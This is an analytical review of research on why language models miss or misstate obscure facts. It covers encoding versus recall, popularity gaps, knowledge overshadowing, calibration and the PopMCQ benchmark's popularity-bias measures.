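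| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

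GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%.

In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves storage more than access. However, recall failures can only occur on facts a model has encoded, and the small model had encoded very few. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it could not recall even with thinking fell from about 90% to 41%, so larger models were also much better at recall.

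### Popular and rare facts

The researchers compared the most popular fifth of facts with the least popular fifth, measured by page views of the facts' articles. The recall columns below show percentages of encoded facts, and the last two also include facts the model recalled only with thinking.

| Model | Encoded, popular | Encoded, rare | Recalled, popular | Recalled, rare | With thinking, popular | With thinking, rare |
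|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 61.2 | 93.8 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 94.5 | 84.7 | 63.3 | 92.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 52.9 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 78.7 | 59.2 | 87.3 | 71.3 |

For GPT-5, the gap between popular and rare facts is 8 points in encoding and 25 points in recall. The paper's introduction describes the recall gap as often exceeding 25 points, but in its detailed results only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash exceed that figure. For most of the 13 models, the recall gap is between 19 and 25 points. Each group has roughly 430 facts, so chance could change these gaps by a few points but could not explain them.

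The small encoding gap is limited evidence that models encode rare and popular facts equally well. If a model encodes over 90% of the rare facts, its encoding gap must be under 10 points, however uneven its knowledge is elsewhere. In the three smallest Gemma models, which encode far fewer of the rare facts, the recall gap is not substantially larger than the encoding gap.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

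A fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded but four out of four to count as known. The effect of this difference can be calculated for a hypothetical model that passes any single task 90% of the time for popular facts and 75% of the time for rare ones. The calculation assumes that the model's results on different tasks are independent and, for simplicity, treats the two wordings of each recall question as one.

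- It passes at least one of two tasks for 1 − 0.10² = 99% of popular facts and 1 − 0.25² = 94% of rare ones, a gap of 5 points.
- It passes both of two tasks for 0.90² = 81% of popular facts and 0.75² = 56% of rare ones, a gap of 25 points.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones, even though the model in the example is equally good at recall and encoding. In practice, results on the two encoding tasks are not independent. The tasks share a passage, so a model that fails one will often fail the other, and the lenient rule helps less than it does in the example. The scoring probably accounts for part of the difference between the two gaps, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

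GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. If recall were judged on the direct questions alone, it would fail to recall 17% of its encoded facts instead of about 35%.

Calderon and colleagues chose the unequal rules on purpose. They argue that producing a fact once is enough to show that the model has stored it, while knowledge of a fact should not depend on how someone asks. Both definitions are reasonable, but they make the sizes of the two gaps hard to compare.

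At a stricter threshold of 0.99, a model passes a task only if every gradable answer is correct. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts at this threshold, so a few lucky completions cannot explain the high encoding rates. Treating partly correct answers differently barely changed the results, and a second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample. All of these checks kept the requirement of one pass for encoding and four for knowledge.

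Another objection is that the passage may let a model work out an answer it never stored. If the text describes an airline based in Johannesburg, "South Africa" is an easy guess. The researchers gave Gemini this example of what to avoid, and their checks for ambiguous or guessable answers removed almost two-thirds of the candidate facts. They also didn't allow thinking in the encoding tasks, to limit inference. Gemma 3 1B had the same passages and encoded only about 14% of the facts, so the text evidently doesn't give the answer away to just any model. However, a larger model is better at guessing from context and may get credit for some facts it only inferred. Testing models on passages about events after their training ended would show how often this happens.

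Even a genuine success in the passage task shows only that the model can produce the fact when given a lot of help. *ShadowBench* (2026) removed help by describing entities without naming them. On little-known entities from entertainment, accuracy dropped by about 21% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether a model can recall a rare fact therefore depends heavily on the cue, and an ordinary question gives less help than a full passage but more than a description with no name.

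### Reverse questions and obscure names

Language models that have learned "A is B" often cannot answer when given B and asked for A, a weakness known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Of the facts GPT-5 did not know when answering without thinking, it failed only in the reverse direction on 46%, only in the direct direction on 24%, and in both on 30%.

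The answer to a reverse question is often the title of the article. A direct question about an obscure band gives the model the band's name, while the reverse question requires the model to produce it. The popularity comparison counts a fact as recalled only if the model answers correctly in both directions, so part of the 25-point gap may reflect difficulty producing obscure names. The model may do better than the gap suggests when a user already has an obscure composer's name and wants a birthplace.

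In multiple choice, reverse questions are no longer harder than direct ones. GPT-5 passed 91% of the reverse questions and 86% of the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall. Multiple choice is a weak test of storage, because a model can find the right answer by ruling out the others. In the question about Love and Money, for example, one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which the question excludes. But elimination also helps with direct questions, so it does not obviously explain why the reverse ones stop being harder.

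### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mostly helps a model recall stored facts and seldom derives new ones. They also considered whether thinking simply makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. But a pass requires a majority of correct answers, which variety alone should not produce.

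Thinking reduced the popularity gap from 25 to 14.5 points in GPT-5 and from 21 to 12.5 in Gemini 3 Pro. The gap narrowed because the models had missed more of the rare facts to begin with, even though thinking recovered a smaller share of them. Without thinking, GPT-5 missed 47% of the rare facts it had encoded and 22% of the popular ones. Thinking recovered 56% of the missed rare facts and 72% of the missed popular ones. The other three models in the table also recovered a smaller share of the missed rare facts than of the popular ones.

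The gap grew in five of the 13 models (GPT-4.1 mini and all four Gemma models). In Gemma 3 27B, for instance, it rose from 24 to 27 points. These five models had no special training for thinking and wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to. The same was true of GPT-4.1, but its gap shrank slightly.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer short factual questions that need no reasoning. They first replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to be useful. However, very long filler made results worse, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

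The rest of the benefit came from what the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the gain, measured by how often at least one of many sampled answers was right. Writing down related facts apparently makes the wanted fact easier to recall, much as the Wikipedia passage does in the encoding test.

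The same process can also produce errors. A model's final answer was more likely to be wrong when its thinking contained invented facts. This is a particular concern for obscure subjects, where the model has fewer correct facts to start from. Better training may still help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

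### Facts with less coverage than Wikipedia's

WikiProfile's rare facts, like the entities in Giordano and Razniewski's study, are obscure only by the standards of Wikipedia, a source that developers are likely to favour in training. WikiProfile omits people and places without an article, so the encoding rates of 95% to 98% do not cover them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent and that the findings may not apply to other text.

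In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. Each question has two documented answers because sources disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 gave a clean answer with at least one of them on all but 2% to 3% of questions, but gave both on only about half. The models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common account. This is only slight evidence about obscure subjects, because an obscure page may cover a well-known subject (one question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth) and Pan and colleagues kept only answers that authoritative sources also support.

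Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Calderon's in a much larger study, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They tested five open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each in Arabic and in English. They called a fact unknown if fewer than two of eight answers were correct. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language, and even among the most popular tenth, at least 58% were unknown for each model. Thinking helped little; in Gemma 4 12B, it raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

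Aijaz and colleagues argue that these facts are missing, not merely hard to extract. For 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight answers contained the right one. A simple classifier trained on the internal states of three of the models could also distinguish known from unknown facts before the model had written anything. Neither result rules out a recall failure, because a model that cannot reach a stored fact may also give eight wrong answers, and its internal state may differ from that of a model about to answer correctly. The researchers did not test for encoding as WikiProfile does, by giving the models the original passages. They concede that whether a fact is absent or permanently out of reach makes no practical difference.

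The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different models on different facts. Gemma 3 27B, which is similar in size to some of the models Aijaz and colleagues used, failed to encode 23% of WikiProfile's more prominent facts. Models of that size may well lack a large share of the facts in Arabic Wikipedia.

*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a shorter account of the WikiProfile work, concludes that many rare facts are stored but hard to access, and that making models or training sets larger may bring smaller gains. For leading models and facts on Wikipedia, the evidence supports the first conclusion, even allowing for the scoring. It also suggests that frequency may improve accuracy partly because repeated mentions help a model recall a fact from a wider range of questions, as well as store it. For small models, and probably for subjects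 that Wikipedia barely covers, missing knowledge remains the more likely explanation for errors, and thinking cannot recover a fact that was never in the training text.

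## Wrong answers that are better known than the truth

When a model can't produce a fact, it often gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Ni and colleagues studied these wrong answers by asking six models who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. The models were ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version from late 2023), Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 7 billion and three sizes of Qwen2.5. All six are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The study measured popularity by the number of Wikidata sitelinks.

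| Question | Wrong answers better known than the truth (five open models) | Median sitelinks of the truth where ChatGPT erred | Median sitelinks of ChatGPT's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 48–64% | 21 | 5 |
| Song performer | 44–60% | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 69–79% | 75 | 186 |

For ChatGPT, the share ranged from about 40% to 70% across the three tasks. Its wrong birthplaces fit the idea of a famous substitute well, since they were mostly large cities and were often repeated. Only 13% of its 8,667 wrong answers were distinct, so it named each place seven or eight times on average.

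ChatGPT's wrong answers about film directors don't fit this pattern, because the typical one was much more obscure than the real director. The scoring may explain part of this, since a name missing from Wikidata counts as having zero sitelinks, and that would include any director the model invented. ChatGPT also got 94% of the films right, so its errors come from a small set of films that may be unusual.

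### What chance would give

Ni and colleagues don't compare these shares with chance. As a rough baseline, if a model picked each wrong answer at random from the correct answers to the questions it missed, its pick would be better known than the truth about half the time, or slightly less because of ties. The shares for films and songs lie on both sides of 50%, so they are weak evidence that models prefer famous names.

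The birthplace figures are harder to explain by chance. Qwen2 got about 10% of the birthplaces right. If it picked its wrong answers at random from the correct answers to all the questions, about 90% of its picks would come from questions it had missed, and these would be better known than the true birthplace at most half the time. Even if all the remaining picks were better known, the total would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%. In fact, 78% of Qwen2's wrong answers were better known than the true birthplace.

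The guesses may still be sensible, since big cities produce the most players, but the models' confidence in them was too high. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters had an average confidence of 0.80 on birthplaces and got 8% of them right.

### Which wrong answers get high confidence

Ni and colleagues used partial Spearman correlations, which remove the influence of other variables, to examine what predicts a model's confidence in its wrong answers. One predictor was the popularity of the wrong answer. Another was how often the wrong answer and the question's subject appear together in Wikipedia.

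The joint count usually predicted confidence better than the answer's own popularity did. Its correlation with confidence was positive for every model on films (0.18 to 0.50) and songs (0.14 to 0.66), while the correlations for popularity ranged from −0.11 to 0.31 on these two tasks. The contrast was sharpest in ChatGPT, where the correlations were 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs for the joint count, and slightly negative for popularity. The link between the joint count and confidence was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones.

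On birthplaces, the joint count was almost uncorrelated with confidence (−0.10 to 0.04), probably because Wikipedia so rarely mentions a player and a city together that the counts varied little. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these results are all correlations, but they suggest that a model may be confident in a wrong answer because it is linked to something in the question, as when the model names a film's producer as its director.

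A wrong answer can also be linked to a generic phrase. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The paper reports that the phrase "computer scientist" has an association score with the wrong society about eight times as high as with the correct one (0.079 against 0.010). This single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

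Wrong answers that are better known than the truth may be rare for obscure subjects, because a model must have learned something about a subject before that knowledge can mislead it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that come from an association with the subject from those that don't. For the least viewed subjects, Llama 3 8B gave a correct answer 5% of the time and an association-driven wrong answer 1% of the time.

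### Knowledge overshadowing

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for such errors. When a prompt contains several conditions, the model may answer as though it contained only the most common ones. When the researchers asked OLMo 7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The second count must be too low, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li, but the imbalance is plausible.

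To test the idea under controlled conditions, the researchers trained models on invented facts. In one task, the model learns where various events took place. Most events in a group took place in, say, Dubai, and a few in Istanbul. After training, the researchers ask about the Istanbul events and measure how often the model wrongly says Dubai. They divide this rate by how often it correctly says Dubai for the Dubai events, which gives the relative error rate, R. If the two rates are 40% and 80%, R is 50%.

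In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted a formula to results from models trained on random strings of tokens:

R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the data. Two more formulas of the same form replace P with L or S. S is the size of the model, and L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words would also suit a question about a politician, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. One model completed this prompt with Kim Jong Un.

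The 2024 results for Llama 2 7B on event locations illustrate the formula. R was 51.2% when the common answer had 10 times as many examples as the rare one and 74.4% when it had 100 times as many, a rise of 23.2 points for a tenfold increase in P. For a ratio of 25 to 1, the formula then predicts 51.2 + 23.2 × log₁₀(25/10) = 60.4%, and the measured rate was 59.4%. For 50 to 1, it predicts 67.4%, and the measured rate was 67.8%.

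Other models fit less well. For Mistral 7B and GPT-J, the error rates at the two middle ratios fall 4 to 9 points below a line drawn the same way through the end points. The formula also can't hold at every ratio. For Llama 2, it would give an error rate above 100% once the common answer had about 1,300 times as many examples as the rare one, and famous and obscure people can easily differ by more than that. Within the range they tested, Zhang and colleagues used the formulas from the random strings to predict error rates in models trained on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, or 4 points for a true rate of 50%.

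The finding about size is the most surprising, since larger models usually know more, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect of P. In the 2024 tests on random strings, the average error rate was 77% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 90% for Llama 2 7B, but these models differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the rate rose only from 77% to 82% with a 17-fold increase in size.

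The training sets were tiny, and the models went through them 40 times. The common and rare prompts were also deliberately alike. In real text, a question about an obscure composer usually includes a name or a title that sets it apart from questions about Morricone. The experiments show that an imbalance in training data can make a model ignore part of a question, but they don't measure the error rate on ordinary questions.

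### Famous names or frequent links

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models prefer the more famous name, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks the model to choose. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first. Gemini had the lowest error rates, but it had also helped write the questions.

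The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of each model's errors. GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting answered 8.2% of questions incorrectly when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% when the wrong scientist was not. If the models had favoured the more famous scientist, these differences would have been reversed.

This result doesn't carry over directly to open questions. To reject the wrong scientist, a model needs a fact about that person, and it is more likely to have learned that fact if the person is famous. In the paper's example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and the choices are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. Einstein's fame may make a model more likely to choose him by mistake, but it also makes him easy to exclude. When someone asks who composed the music for an obscure film,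 facts about Morricone are much less useful for excluding him.

Many of the errors came from models failing to use facts they could state when asked directly, a problem related to the recall failures in WikiProfile. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, and between 36% and 80% of a model's errors were on questions where it had answered both of these correctly. When the researchers put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors.

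The proposed explanation is that a strong link between a person and one detail in the description outweighs the fact that rules that person out. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* by training three small models on 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared some facts, but the training text repeated one shared fact more often for the first person and another more often for the second. The bigger this imbalance, the more a question mentioning one of these facts pushed the model towards the person for whom the fact had been repeated more often.

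The effect varied greatly between models. At the largest imbalance, switching from one person's frequent fact to the other's changed the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.8 per token in Ministral 3 and 1.07 in Llama 3.2. Since the people were invented and the imbalance was in which facts went with whom, this is good evidence that frequent links between a person and a fact can influence an answer without any difference in fame.

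### Names with several meanings

When entities share a name, as the Colorado Rivers do, a model can also give an answer that is true of the better-known one but not of the one in the question.

In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 49 names that belong to both a company and something else, such as an animal, a place or a person. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings when asked about each one explicitly. They then asked for a property that should show which meaning was intended, such as a date of birth for the person or a founding year for the company. They counted an answer as correct if it was about the right kind of thing, even if the date was wrong.

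The researchers also had each model sort the names into groups, to see which meaning it used when the prompt favoured neither. The models then interpreted the property question correctly 85.4% of the time when it concerned that meaning and 74.5% when it concerned the other. Stating the type ("company Apple") raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%.

Those averages don't measure the effect of preference well, because the questions about companies were easier. When sorting names like Puma and Kiwi, all the models preferred the animal or fruit to the company. Yet they interpreted the name correctly in every question about a company's founding year, compared with only 64% of questions about an animal's speed and 81% of those about a fruit's colour. A founding year clearly suggests a company, whereas a question about a Jaguar's speed could also refer to the car.

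Comparing names is fairer when the question is the same. The table shows results for questions asking for a date of birth, with Wikipedia page views over about nine years.

| Name | Views of the person (millions) | Views of the company (millions) | Models that took it as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.4 | 23.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Disney | 31.7 | 20.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Ford | 14.0 | 14.6 | 5 of 6 |
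| Dell | 3.6 | 7.3 | 1 of 6 |
| Boeing | 0.7 | 10.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Ferrero | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4 of 6 |

For the ten names of this kind, the models chose the right meaning 94% of the time when the person had more page views than the company (three names) and 48% of the time when the person had fewer (seven names). Ten names are too few for a precise estimate, and Ferrero shows that page views don't decide every case. Still, the difference is large, and the models had already shown that they could describe the people. Llama 3 named William Boeing as a founder but gave the company's founding date instead of his date of birth.

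*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests whether a model recognises about 12,000 human names as names of people when each differs by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral or other non-human thing. It leaves out names that match a non-human entity exactly. The AmbER sets, an older collection, include entities with identical names, but test whether a search system finds the right documents. Neither measures how often a closed-book model, asked about one of two people with the same full name, describes the more famous one.

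### Flagging answers that are probably wrong

Ni and colleagues used popularity to correct the models' confidence by training a small neural network to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Its inputs are the language model's original confidence, the popularity of the question's subject and of the answer, and how often the two appear together. For each model and type of question, they trained the network on half of the answers, already marked right or wrong, and tested it on the other half.

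| Method | Mean confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Right and wrong answers correctly separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression, without popularity | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Network with all popularity signals | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

Most of the drop in calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050 comes from training on marked answers rather than from popularity data. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts the confidence scale to match past accuracy, did slightly better without that data. When Ni and colleagues trained the same network on confidence alone, its calibration error was 0.052.

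Popularity mainly helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can't do this well because it gives answers with the same original confidence the same new confidence. The improvement was large for films (from 82% to 91%) and small for birthplaces (from 69% to 72%). Most of the improvement came from the joint count, which on its own separated 88% of the film answers correctly. In effect, the method checks whether Wikipedia mentions the film and the proposed director together, so it is partly a crude fact-check and needs access to outside text. When the models estimated the popularity signals themselves, the average gain shrank from 6.6 points to 1.9.

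Rejecting answers just because they are famous would discard many correct ones. For all six models, correct directors and performers were typically better known than wrong ones. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were better known than its correct ones, but the reverse was true for Llama 3.

Tong and colleagues detect wrong answers without using outside text. They remove the word or phrase in the question that most affects the model's choice between two names and see how the answer changes. If the model was wrong, removing a misleading detail often makes it switch to the right name, whereas a model that was right more often becomes undecided. When the model had the facts needed to answer questions about scientists, the method scored a right answer better than a wrong one 91% of the time. However, the method needs two candidate names, which an open question doesn't supply.

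### Changing the answer with contrastive decoding

Zhang and colleagues designed CoDA to produce the right answer, not just flag a wrong one. It increases the influence of the part of the question to which the model gives too little weight. To do this, it uses contrastive decoding, which here means comparing the model's predictions for the full question with its predictions when one word is missing.

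Take the question "Who is a very famous African researcher in machine learning?", to which a Qwen model replied Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. CoDA hides one word of the question at a time and records how the probabilities of possible next tokens change. If hiding "African" changes little, the model was probably ignoring it. CoDA then scores each candidate y by

log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without "African")

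In an invented example, Bengio has a probability of 0.50 with the word and 0.60 without it, while a researcher from Senegal has 0.10 with it and 0.02 without it. Bengio's score is log(0.50/0.60) = −0.18 and the Senegalese researcher's is log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, so the answer changes to the Senegalese researcher. The score is high for any candidate that the word makes much more likely in relative terms, even a very unlikely one. CoDA limits this by excluding tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability. Tokens that reach this threshold only when the word is present get a similar score, with a common baseline subtracted.

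CoDA needs no extra training, and it improved accuracy on tests designed to provoke overshadowing. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 41% to 65% on questions about the dates of invented events, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on passages in which the researchers had replaced the usual answer with another.

The gains almost disappeared on ordinary factual questions. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions and from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA, but fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The kind of overshadowing CoDA corrects therefore seems to cause few of Llama 2's everyday errors, or else the method misses most of them.

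For obscure subjects, the correct answer often ranks too low in the model's predictions to recover. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines cases in which Mistral 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.95. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, the correct token had a median rank of 5 or 6. On PopQA, the median was between 16 and 42, depending on the model, and 19% to 35% of correct tokens ranked below 100th. CoDA keeps only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, at most five others can qualify, since each needs at least 0.0095 and only 0.05 remains. CoDA would therefore have discarded the correct token in more than half of these PopQA cases before comparing any scores.

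## Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong options

Researchers can choose how famous the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are, which helps them test whether fame influences a model's errors. This is hard to test with open questions, where they don't control which wrong answers the model considers. Abdallah and colleagues varied the fame of the wrong options in PopMCQ, a benchmark from August 2026. The correct answer to one of its questions is Marie de' Medici, but the open model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, whose popularity score is nearly three times as high. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.276, only slightly above the 0.25 it would have given each of the four options if it had no preference, so this error may be little more than a guess.

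### Six versions of each question

PopMCQ has 12,210 questions from four existing datasets. Most (9,584) come from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named entities. The rest come from Natural Questions (1,050), WebQuestions (702), and MuSiQue (874), whose questions require combining several facts.

For each question, the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct answer and asked for 20 wrong ones, some well known, some moderately known and some obscure. GPT-4o also rated how plausible each one was, from 0 to 100. The researchers then scored every option by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 and divided by the highest score in the question, so the most popular option always scores 1. An option without an article scores 0. A fixed rule used these scores to choose three wrong options for each version:

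| Version | Wrong options |
|---|---|
| S1 | Three at random |
| S2 | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer |
| S3 | Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the right answer |
| S4 | The most popular one and two of medium popularity |
| S5 | Three less popular than the right answer |
| S6 | The most popular one and the two least popular; the right answer is "None of the above" |

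The question and the right answer stay the same from S1 to S5, and the order of the options is random. Any consistent difference in accuracy must therefore come from the wrong options.

The sample leans towards obscure answers, though. Abdallah and colleagues kept only questions for which GPT-4o had generated at least three wrong answers more popular than the right one, so questions with very famous answers are missing. The median popularity score of the right answers ranges from 0.09 to 0.17 across the question sets.

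S5 is also a mixture of reversed questions and ordinary S1 questions, so it will understate any effect of fame. When a question had too few suitable candidates for S3, S4 or S5, the researchers used the S1 options instead. This probably happened often in S5, because an obscure right answer has few rivals that are even more obscure. The results on MuSiQue confirm that it happened, because 21 of the 22 open models chose options that were more popular on average than the right answers. This would be impossible if every question were a true S5 question, in which no option is more popular than the right answer.

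### What the measures of bias can show

The 22 open models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and include versions of Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Phi. The researchers took the letter with the highest probability as a model's answer. Besides accuracy, they reported three measures of attraction to fame:

- The correlation is the Spearman correlation between whether the chosen option is right and how popular it is. A negative value means that popular choices tend to be wrong.
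- The high-popularity selection rate is how often the model chooses one of the two most popular options out of the four.
- The popularity gap is the average popularity of the chosen options minus that of the right answers.

In S2, all three measures depend mostly on how the researchers built the questions. The average correlation was −0.88 in S2, compared with −0.29 in S1, and Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic preference for famous options. But the right answer is always the least popular option in S2, so right choices have low popularity scores and wrong choices have high ones, regardless of how the model chooses.

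The correlation for a model that ignores popularity can be estimated. If the model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, every right choice is less popular than every wrong one, and no two choices have the same popularity score, the correlation is −√(3a(1 − a)). For random guessing, a is 0.25 and the correlation is −0.75. The correlation is closer to −1 if many of the wrong choices have the same score. A strongly negative value in S2 is therefore not enough to tell a biased model from one that picks letters at random.

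The formula also explains some of the differences between models. On EntityQuestions in S2, Falcon 7B got 27% right and had a correlation of −0.92, while Phi-4 got 73% right and had a correlation of −0.75. Falcon's more negative correlation is not clear evidence of more bias, because its accuracy is close to chance and the formula gives −0.77 for Phi-4's accuracy. The same objection applies to the finding that bias persists in larger models. The correlation changed only from −0.895 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to −0.845 in the largest, but the design would produce a strongly negative value for both.

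Random guessing gives a high-popularity selection rate of 50%, which Abdallah and colleagues use as the neutral value. But in S2 the two most popular options are both wrong, so a model that is more accurate than chance should have a lower rate. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, its rate is (1 − a) × 2/3, where a is its accuracy. Llama 3 8B answered 45.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly in S2, so an even spread would give a rate of 54.5% × 2/3 = 36.3%, but the reported rate is 51.7%.

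This is probably weak evidence of attraction, because the calculation seems to have counted all three famous wrong options as highly popular, perhaps due to ties. If it had counted only the two most popular, 95% of the model's errors would have been on those two, instead of the 67% expected from a model indifferent to fame. But the other models have almost exactly the same share. On EntityQuestions it is between 94% and 97% for all 22 models, including Falcon 7B, and a model that is nearly guessing would not avoid the third option so consistently. The popularity gaps also imply that the wrong options models chose in S2 had an average score of about 0.95 or more, so the three were often almost equally popular. If all three were usually counted, even a model indifferent to fame would have a selection rate only slightly below its error rate.

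In S2, models choose popular wrong answers 53.6% of the time on average across all models and question sets, and the average error rate is 56.2%. The paper's abstract gives the rate of popular wrong answers as 66%, but that is the rate for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue.

### Accuracy with famous and random options

Accuracy is a better test, because the design doesn't determine it. A model attracted to famous options should do worse in S2 than in S1. The table averages the published accuracies of the 22 open models, in percent:

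| Question set | S1 (random) | S2 (three famous) | S4 (one famous) | S5 (less famous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 44.9 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 44.6 |
| Natural Questions | 43.4 | 44.7 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| MuSiQue | 35.3 | 36.9 | 32.5 | 36.5 |
| WebQuestions | 46.3 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.2 |

On EntityQuestions, which supplies more than three-quarters of the benchmark, all 22 models did better when every wrong option was famous. Phi-2 improved the most, from 45.5% to 67.9%. Abdallah and colleagues explain that the most famous candidates often have little to do with the question and are easy to rule out, while randomly chosen ones may fit it better. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their questions about pairs of scientists.

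This explanation also weakens Abdallah and colleagues' claim that plausibility can't account for their results. They base that claim on the weak correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and popularity (0.19 to 0.23). But if famous options are easier to rule out, S1 and S2 differ in plausibility as well as fame. An average correlation across all the candidates is weak evidence about the three most famous ones. Since GPT-4o rated every candidate, the researchers could have compared famous and obscure options with equal ratings.

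Among the open models, the best evidence that famous options mislead comes from WebQuestions, where accuracy fell by 3.7 points from S1 to S2 and 19 of the 22 models did worse. But all the models saw the same options, so their results are not independent, and a few hundred unusually convincing wrong options could have caused the drop. Accuracy on S4 was also 2 to 5 points below S1 on three of the four sets, which suggests an effect. However, S4 has only one famous option alongside two of medium popularity, and those two may also be more plausible than random ones.

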